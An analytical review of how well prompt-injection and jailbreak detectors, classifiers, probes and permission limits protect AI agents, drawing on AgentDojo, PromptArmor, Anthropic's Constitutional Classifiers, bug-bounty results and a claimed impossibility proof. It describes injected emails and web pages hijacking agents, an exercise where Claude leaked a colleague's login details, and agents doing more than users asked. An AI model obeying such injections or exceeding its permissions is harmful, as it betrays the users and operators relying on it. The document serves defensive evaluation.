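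Changing the question Qwen3 was asked improved detection more than replacing Qwen3 with another detector would have. When it had to choose between "harmless" and four named kinds of risk, Qwen3 still caught every injection in a tool result and flagged far fewer harmless records. The same change made GPT-5 mini miss 81% of these injections. That figure may overstate the problem, because it counts an injection as a miss if GPT-5 mini labelled it as a different risk, even though an operator would still have blocked it.

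Qwen3 had the best overall result in the study, but its false-positive rate of 16% is still too high for automatic blocking. That rate comes from about 80 harmless records, so the true value could plausibly be between 10% and 26%.

When asked only whether a record was safe or unsafe, every detector Chen and colleagues tested, whether a general-purpose model or a specialised guardrail, had a balanced accuracy between 49% and 59%. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are recalculated from the results for each kind of fault, because the published averages for unsafe records appear to include the harmless ones, which makes the guardrails seem better at detection than they were. The results on this question don't support the paper's conclusion that general-purpose models consistently outperform specialised guardrails.

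Detectors that handled structured data better tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.80 with one test of that ability), but scores were almost unrelated to how well the same models resist jailbreaks (0.05). These correlations are rough because they come from at most 20 detectors, and they don't show what causes good detection. Still, an operator choosing a detector for an agent shouldn't rely on jailbreak scores. Detectors were also more accurate on records with 15 or more steps than on those with five. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because tool descriptions take up most of a short record and distract the detector from what the agent is doing.

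### PromptArmor and the tasks that detectors interrupt

A detector that finds an injection can either stop the task or remove the injected text and let the agent continue. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested removal. A general-purpose model reads each tool result and copies out any injected text it finds, and software then deletes the matching passage.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, whose simulated agents handle email, travel, banking and chat. AgentDojo combines user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases, and the researchers ran four well-known styles of injection on each, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. In each case, the attack counted as successful if any of the four styles worked. The table's figures are percentages.

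| Defence | Clean results flagged | Injected results missed | User tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3 | 54.5 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.3 | 0.5 | 76.4 | 0.1 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 51.4 | 6.8 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 28.4 | 22.0 | 29.7 | 18.9 |
| DataSentinel | 0.1 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 38.6 |
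| Tool filter | – | – | 18.8 | 0.8 |

With GPT-4.1 as the detector, the agent completed more of its users' tasks than with no defence, because the injections no longer diverted it. ProtectAI's classifier cut completed tasks by more than half. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the test, also found that the company's classifier had too many false positives and made the agent much less useful.

False positives can't fully explain why agents complete fewer tasks when a detector is used. DataSentinel flagged only one clean result in 1,000, yet completed tasks fell by 18 percentage points. Correct flags probably also stop agents from finishing tasks. When *AgentDojo* tested ProtectAI's classifier, any flagged result ended the whole task. If a hostile email arrives among 30 ordinary ones, a correct flag leaves the user without a summary of any of them. An attacker could use this to disrupt someone's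 work without gaining control of the agent.

Deleting text avoids this, but a false flag may then remove something the user needed. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.6%, an agent that reads 50 clean results has roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false flag, if flags are independent. If the deleted sentence gave the new rehearsal date, the secretary would get a summary without the date and no sign that anything was missing. An operator could reduce this risk by telling the user whenever the software removes a passage.

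The results also suggest that a model can check its own inputs, even for attacks that would mislead it during a task. GPT-4.1 carried out more than half of the attacks when it worked as an agent, but missed only about one injected result in 800 when it was asked to detect them. The wording of the question mattered here too, since Shi and colleagues found that simple prompts didn't work well.

These are the best figures for any detector in this section, and they come from the developers' own test on four familiar styles of attack. AgentDojo isn't easy for every detector, since PIGuard did poorly on it in Liu's test. No attacks succeeded with GPT-4.1 in 629 cases, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the cases reuse the same 97 user tasks.

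### When the agent resists by itself

With no detector (the "None" row), 45.5% of the attacks failed. An operator using a detector that never flagged anything could therefore have reported that nearly half of all attacks were unsuccessful.

As with jailbreaks, the attack success rate depends on the agent as well as the detector. Suppose one company's detector misses 10% of injections and its agent carries out half of those, so 5% of attacks succeed. A second company's detector misses 50%, but its agent carries out only 2% of those, so 1% succeed. The second company's system is safer even though its detector is much worse. If the first company switched to the second company's detector and its agent still carried out half of the missed injections, its attack success rate would rise to 25%.

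Comparing attack success rates with the detector on and off is better than reporting a single rate, but it can still be misleading. A detector may mainly catch attacks that the agent would have ignored anyway, as JBShield did with jailbreaks, in which case it would prevent little harm despite its high detection rate.

An attack may also fail because the agent makes a mistake while carrying out the attacker's task. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent completes every step of that task, so an agent that begins to forward a file but gets the address wrong would count as having withstood the attack. A more capable agent might therefore suffer more successful attacks without being easier to fool.

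Testing detectors on fixed records keeps the agent's own resistance to attacks from affecting the detectors' scores. *TraceSafe* ends a record at the injected result, before the agent has responded. Pramod and colleagues took 947 AgentDojo runs in which an injection had reached the agent and had a model write two kinds of continuation. In one the agent obeys the injection, which the detector has to flag, and in the other the agent ignores it, which the detector has to pass.

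With a false-positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's current action caught 99.7% of the injections that the agent obeyed. One that judged the action from the current message alone caught 81.5%. The first monitor raised its first flag in time to stop the harm in 94.9% of cases and the second in 62.4%, although the window for doing so was usually only two messages long. The false-positive rate of the monitor that judged the conversation's tasks considered together never fell below 63%.

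This is strong evidence that an agent's monitor should judge actions in context. But all the injections used one style of attack, and good results required a fairly large monitor. The action monitor's AUC was 0.98 with the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 0.81 with the two-billion-parameter version.

Testing a detector on a fixed record of an agent's run can't show how the complete system will perform, because a real agent may react to a warning or try something else after a block. An operator therefore needs each detector's error rates to choose between detectors, and a test of the whole system to estimate how often attacks will succeed.

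### Permission limits and user confirmation

An email cannot make an agent pay anyone if ordinary software, rather than an instruction to the model, prevents the agent from making payments. This holds however cleverly the attacker writes and however many emails arrive. A detector that misses some attacks cannot provide the same guarantee.

The guarantee covers only what the limit forbids. The choir secretary's agent needs to send email, so an injection could still make it send an email she didn't want sent. Limiting recipients to people in her address book would stop the agent from sending the singers' details to a stranger, but not from falsely telling every singer that the rehearsal has moved.

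Limits can also prevent useful work. *AgentDojo* introduced a tool filter in which a model lists the tools it needs before it starts, and software removes the rest. The filter cut attack success to 7.5% in the original study. In the PromptArmor comparison, it cut attack success to 0.8%, but the agent completed only 18.8% of its users' tasks, about 71% fewer than without the filter. The model may have chosen its tools badly, so a carefully written limit for a known job might block much less useful work. *AgentDojo* also warns that the filter may fail when a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation.

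Rules for each task can be more precise. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes Progent, a system that writes a policy from the user's request and updates it after tool results. Updating lets the agent respond to what it finds, but hostile text in those results could also influence the policy. CaMeL, which Pramod and colleagues call a strong defence, avoids this by dividing the work between two models. One makes the plan without seeing any tool results, and the other reads the results but makes no decisions. An injection can't add a step to the plan, though it might still supply a false date. However, the planner can't react to what the emails contain, so a request such as "do what Maria asks" is difficult to carry out.

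Asking the user to confirm an action works differently, because the user knows what she wanted. If the software shows her each email's real recipient and full message and waits for her approval, no email is sent without her consent. None of these studies measured whether users read each request. Suppose she approves 40 actions a day and one in 1,000 comes from an injection. She would see a malicious request about once every 25 days, after roughly a thousand legitimate ones, and by then she may be approving requests without reading them.

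An operator could ask for confirmation only when a detector flags an action. If the detector flagged 10% of harmless actions, the secretary would get about four questions a day and might read them properly. But any attack that the detector missed would go ahead without a question. For payments and deletions, which are hard to reverse, asking every time may be worth the annoyance.

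## How do deployed classifiers hold up against persistent attackers?

Tests on stored attacks don't measure how well a detector holds up against people who learn from each refusal and try something else. The most direct way to measure this is to pay people to attack the detector. Anthropic has done this with several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

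### Training from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025. The "constitution" is a list, in plain language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. The developers turn this list into training data in five steps:

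1. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes requests for every category on the list.
2. The same model writes harmless and harmful answers, and another model removes any refusals.
3. Software makes more varied copies by translating and rewording the examples and adding known styles of jailbreak.
4. A model writes further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
5. The developers add harmless messages from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

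If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. But generated messages may differ from real ones, and Anthropic later suggested that data closer to production traffic could improve the classifiers.

The 2025 system had two classifiers, one that read the request and one that read the answer as Claude wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if any estimate exceeded a set threshold.

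Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. A software error sent testers up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak.

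The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic trained a second version for chemical weapons only and ran automated tests on it. This version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing. These two increases are often quoted beside the 3,000 hours of human testing, which were spent attacking the much stricter prototype.

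### Reading the answer with the question

Suppose the bookshop's assistant writes "It was the gardener". A classifier that reads only the answer can't tell whether this reveals the end of a detective novel or says who watered the plants. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that attackers had exploited this kind of weakness in the older design. Their methods also made Claude less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%. An attacker who uses such methods may get wrong instructions, but the difference between the two results suggests that other methods could reduce accuracy less.

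Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It needed no new kind of training, because the old input classifier already worked well in this role. But a larger model had to check every answer, which made the system about 50% more expensive to run than the old pair of classifiers.

### The cascade and the probe

To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. If the first stage costs c<sub>1</sub> per exchange, the second costs c<sub>2</sub>, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

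c = c<sub>1</sub> + e·c<sub>2</sub>.

The first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second stage on everything, with the first stage making up 77% of that cost. A more efficient second-stage classifier reduced the cost further, and together the changes made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier.

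The January 2026 system replaces the small classifier with an activation probe that reads every layer of the guarded model but takes almost no compute to run.

The difficulty in training such a probe is that each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Two answers may share a harmless opening and differ only in how they end. If the training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to give the opening a score of about 0.5, which is wrong for both. Anthropic makes two changes. It first averages the probe's raw scores, z, over the last M tokens, where M is 16:

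z̄<sub>t</sub> = (z<sub>t</sub> + z<sub>t−1</sub> + … + z<sub>t−M+1</sub>) / M.

It then weights the penalty at each token by

w<sub>t</sub> = e<sup>z̄<sub>t</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>s</sub> e<sup>z̄<sub>s</sub></sup>.

If an answer has only three positions, with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2, the last one gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful answer as harmless without a penalty. In a harmless answer, nearly all the penalty falls on the passage with the highest score. This matters because one high score is enough to stop an answer, and a long answer has many passages that the probe could wrongly score high. In Anthropic's tests, the two changes together worked better than either alone.

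The probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges combines both:

z<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 z<sub>classifier</sub>.

This system needs 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design. The original design added 23.7% to the computing Claude itself uses. If the rebuilt version needs as much as the original, this system adds about 0.8%.

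### The fall from 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic ran the new system on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million, compared with 3,800 per million in the first paper, but the two systems covered different subjects and guarded different models at different times. The table compares the four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with intervals calculated from the published counts.

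| System | Relative cost | Production flag rate | High-risk findings | Testers' queries | Findings per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

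The rebuilt 2025 design already flagged only 0.073% of traffic. On these figures, about 93% of the total fall from 0.38% came before Anthropic added the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. The final system also flags more traffic than either of the two designs before it. The probe may be part of the reason, because on a public set of conversations it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did at the same overall flag rate. The final system's clearest improvement over the earlier designs is that it costs less to run.

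A low flag rate limits false positives but doesn't show how many attacks get through, so the argument that the system is secure depends on the last three columns of the table.

### What the paid testers found

An attack counts as a high-risk finding if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found one such attack on the final system in about 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours, and the person who found it reported spending 30 hours on it. Nobody found a way to get all eight questions answered at that level of detail.

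The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If findings occur independently and at a constant rate, the exact 95% Poisson interval for the expected count is 6.9 to 22.2 for 13 findings and 0.24 to 7.2 for two. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the intervals in the table. Rounded to the nearest tenth, the interval for the exchange classifier contains the whole interval for the 2025 design.

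Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is more informative. If the first two systems were equally hard to attack, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of their 15 findings about 25% of the time. The same calculation for the first and last systems gives 15%. Neither result is strong evidence of a difference. The evidence is somewhat better for the three newer systems combined, which had eight findings in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to attack than the first system, they would have had eight or fewer of the 21 findings only about 4% of the time.

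These calculations assume that the campaigns were otherwise alike, which they weren't. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with marking guides. These changes probably helped the testers. Anthropic also stopped charging queries against their credits, which may have led them to send more queries for each finding and so lowered the rate without making the system safer. The guarded models differed too, but Anthropic argues that this matters little because earlier work found that a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on its classifiers.

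### Why this isn't a miss rate

A rate of five findings per million queries can be far lower than the share of attacks the classifier misses. Suppose a tester sends 2,000 queries, gets 300 of them past the classifier, and uses the results to work out a method that gets six questions answered. The classifier has missed 15% of the queries, but the campaign records one finding in 2,000, or 0.05%. Once the tester has a working method, later queries that use it may succeed nearly every time.

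A separate test in *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows how much attack success rate and discovery rate can differ. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from testers, attacks succeeded against the best version of the probe about 1.4% of the time, roughly 2,800 times the final system's discovery rate. The 1.4% does not predict the success rate in deployment, because the exchanges were fixed and the probe was tested alone.

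Anthropic also limited the denominator to queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This limit would have excluded testers who were rarely refused, too.

Language models wrote a marking guide for each question from an unguarded model's answers, then scored the testers' answers against it to determine which findings counted. A grader that missed correct details could keep an attack below six questions and make the system look safer than it was. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, independently re-judged every apparent success. That removes false successes but can't recover real ones that the first judge missed.

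Results depend even more on who does the testing. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results are therefore evidence that the system stops most skilled people with limited time, but not that it would stop a well-equipped group.

### When a second detector helps

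Adding a detector helps most when the two make different mistakes. Let m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> be the miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses. Then

P(both miss) = m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(m<sub>1</sub>(1 − m<sub>1</sub>)m<sub>2</sub>(1 − m<sub>2</sub>)).

If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. If the misses correlate at 0.5, 12% do. Over ten attempts, assuming the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets past both detectors is 34% with independent misses and 72% with correlated misses.

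An operator who flags a message when either of two detectors flags it gets the false positives of both. If each detector flags 1% of harmless messages, the pair flags about 2% when their errors are independent and 1.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Operators should therefore compare the pair with a single detector whose threshold has been lowered to give the same false-positive rate. If that single detector misses 13% of attacks, a pair that misses 12% isn't worth the extra computing, but one that misses 4% probably is.

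Flagging a message only when both detectors agree has the opposite effect. If the detectors' errors are independent, false positives fall from 1% to 0.01%, but misses rise from 20% to 36%. A cascade works this way if its second stage can clear messages that the first stage flagged. Anthropic limits the extra misses by setting the first stage's threshold low, so that it flags the great majority of known attacks. If the first stage missed only 2%, the cascade would miss 21.6%, compared with 20% for the second stage alone.

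Averaging the scores, as Anthropic's final system does, is often better than either rule because it uses how confident each detector is. If few harmless messages score high on both detectors, few have a high average, so the operator can lower the threshold without adding false positives. In Anthropic's tests, combining the probe with a separate classifier worked much better than using either alone, while combining two separate classifiers helped little. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers. Anthropic chose the weights using the same data it tested the system on, but equal weights did almost as well, so this probably made little difference.

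Those correlations come from attacks that people had already written. An attacker who can see the system's responses will look for messages that both detectors miss, and these may be more common than the stored attacks suggest.

Detectors can also fail together when they depend on the same assumption. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a malicious prompt that read like routine work. Claude sent the colleague's login details to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences check whether an action fits what the user wants, and they missed the attack because the user had typed the instruction. A second detector built on the same check would presumably have missed it too. Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files and network addresses the agent could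 reach would have stopped the attack.

### Prompt injection after many attempts

The same article reports that prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. It gives these figures just after listing system prompts, classifiers, probes and training as defences, so a reader could easily assume that they reflect all four combined.

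These figures probably measure the model's own resistance. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives the corresponding results for Opus 4.7 as 6.0% when it reasons before answering and 4.8% when it doesn't. In the card, Anthropic treats probes as additional safeguards and reports their effect in other tests. According to the card, the test used a fixed pool of attacks that the security company Gray Swan had selected because they worked on several models. The attacks are called "adaptive" because of how people first developed them, but nobody adjusted them to Opus 4.7 during this test. The pool covers 19 scenarios, and Anthropic now considers it too easy for current models.

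Other tests do show what added detectors contribute. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each scenario, and the added detectors were probes that read tool results. The browser tests used ten attempts per scenario and added Anthropic's "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that can block the agent's actions. The table combines results from the Opus 4.8 card and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. All the results are for models that reason before answering.

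| Test and model | Successful attempts, model alone | With detectors | Scenarios broken, model alone | With detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 0.43% | 24 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
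| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

A detector can stop most attempts and still do little against an attacker who keeps trying. In the coding test, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 4.8 by 70%, but they cut the number of scenarios broken at least once by only 35%. In the computer-use test, they made no real difference to the number of scenarios broken at least once. On Opus 5, by contrast, the probes cut both coding measures by about 70%.

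Attempts in these tests are far from independent. If every attempt against Opus 4.8 with probes had an independent 2.09% chance of success, 200 attempts would break nearly 99% of the coding scenarios. They broke 37.5%, so most of the successes must come from a minority of vulnerable scenarios. An operator would learn more from what those scenarios have in common than from the average success rate.

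The browser results are the strongest, and they support using detectors at two points. Anthropic says that the probes and the action classifier fail independently because the probes check what comes in and the action classifier checks what goes out. Checking at different points makes independence more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since one misleading web page could affect both, and the card gives no measured correlation between their failures. Professional testers developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, so the results may not hold for attacks developed against auto mode. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

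Some safeguards help less. In an earlier browser test with up to 100 attempts, Anthropic found that its older safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also makes errors that don't involve attackers. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of cases in which Claude does more than the user asked. Some operators may care about those misses as much as missed attacks. Anthropic introduced auto mode partly because users were approving about 93% of the permission requests they saw and paying less attention as the number of requests grew.

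### Other laboratories and adaptive attackers

Comparable figures from other companies are hard to find. The closest come from a newer injection test that Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers, and British and American government institutes. It uses 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work on several models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once, as reported in Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

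| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given here | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested the others through their public services, which may have included them. The table therefore doesn't measure how well OpenAI's or Meta's detectors work. If their services did include detectors, the gap between the models alone would be larger than the table shows. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, which is a reason for caution, although Gray Swan's attacks weren't chosen to favour Claude.

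Tests with a fixed pool of attacks don't measure how well a defence holds up against attackers who adapt to it. A 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, examined twelve defences and found that such attackers can get past many that do well against known attacks.

Anthropic points out that its automated tests are also unusually favourable to the attacker, who practises on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and they risk being noticed if they keep trying. That risk matters less in indirect injection, where the attacker may have no account to lose.

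### What the NIST scientist's proof assumes

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that a perfect guardrail cannot exist. The peer-reviewed magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the work in May 2026. According to NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, the proof implies that for every AI system there is some prompt that would make it break its rules.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It first assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite for this system, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. A "checker" is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof.

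Now take a forbidden prompt x and a large number n, and consider this statement:

T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so they can output only finitely many prompts, and T must be true for some forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could accept a proof of T for one of them. A short program could then go through all prompts and proofs in order, stop at the first proof that the checker accepts, and output that prompt. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program only has to store n, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits, or 20 bits when n is a million. The program would be shorter than n bits and output that prompt, which contradicts T. The checker can therefore never accept such a proof, even though T is sometimes true.

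Vassilev's argument shows that a statement about the length of computer programs is unprovable, but a guardrail doesn't have to prove such a statement to flag a prompt as harmful. Vassilev then concludes, without deriving it, that some forbidden prompts will evade any policy. This conclusion can't hold for every guardrail, because one that blocks all prompts misses no attacks.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides whether an agent may run a program. It argues that, for any non-trivial class of dangerous behaviour, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. An operator could still block every dangerous program by accepting some false positives, but the theorem does not establish how many there would be in practice.

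Real models accept only a limited amount of text, so Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for that case, which assumes there are far fewer rules than possible prompts. With a finite number of prompts, however, a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Nobody could write or search such a list, as Vassilev says, but the obstacle is a lack of resources, not a logical impossibility. The second proof also has a gap. In one of its two cases T is false, so a checker's failure to prove T doesn't show that a true statement is unprovable, as the theorem claims.

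Even if every step of the proof held, it would show only that an undetected attack exists. As Vassilev notes, it gives attackers no method for finding one. It also doesn't establish how many attempts or how much time and money an attacker would need, so the theorem applies equally to a guardrail that fails on the second message and one that takes a century to break.

Vassilev's advice depends on that missing quantity. He recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating guardrails against each one and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that he aims to make new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

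Paid testing gives a rough estimate of how much time an attacker would need. The testers made one high-risk finding in 1,736 hours, which is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours per finding. A group with better tools than the testers had would need less time.
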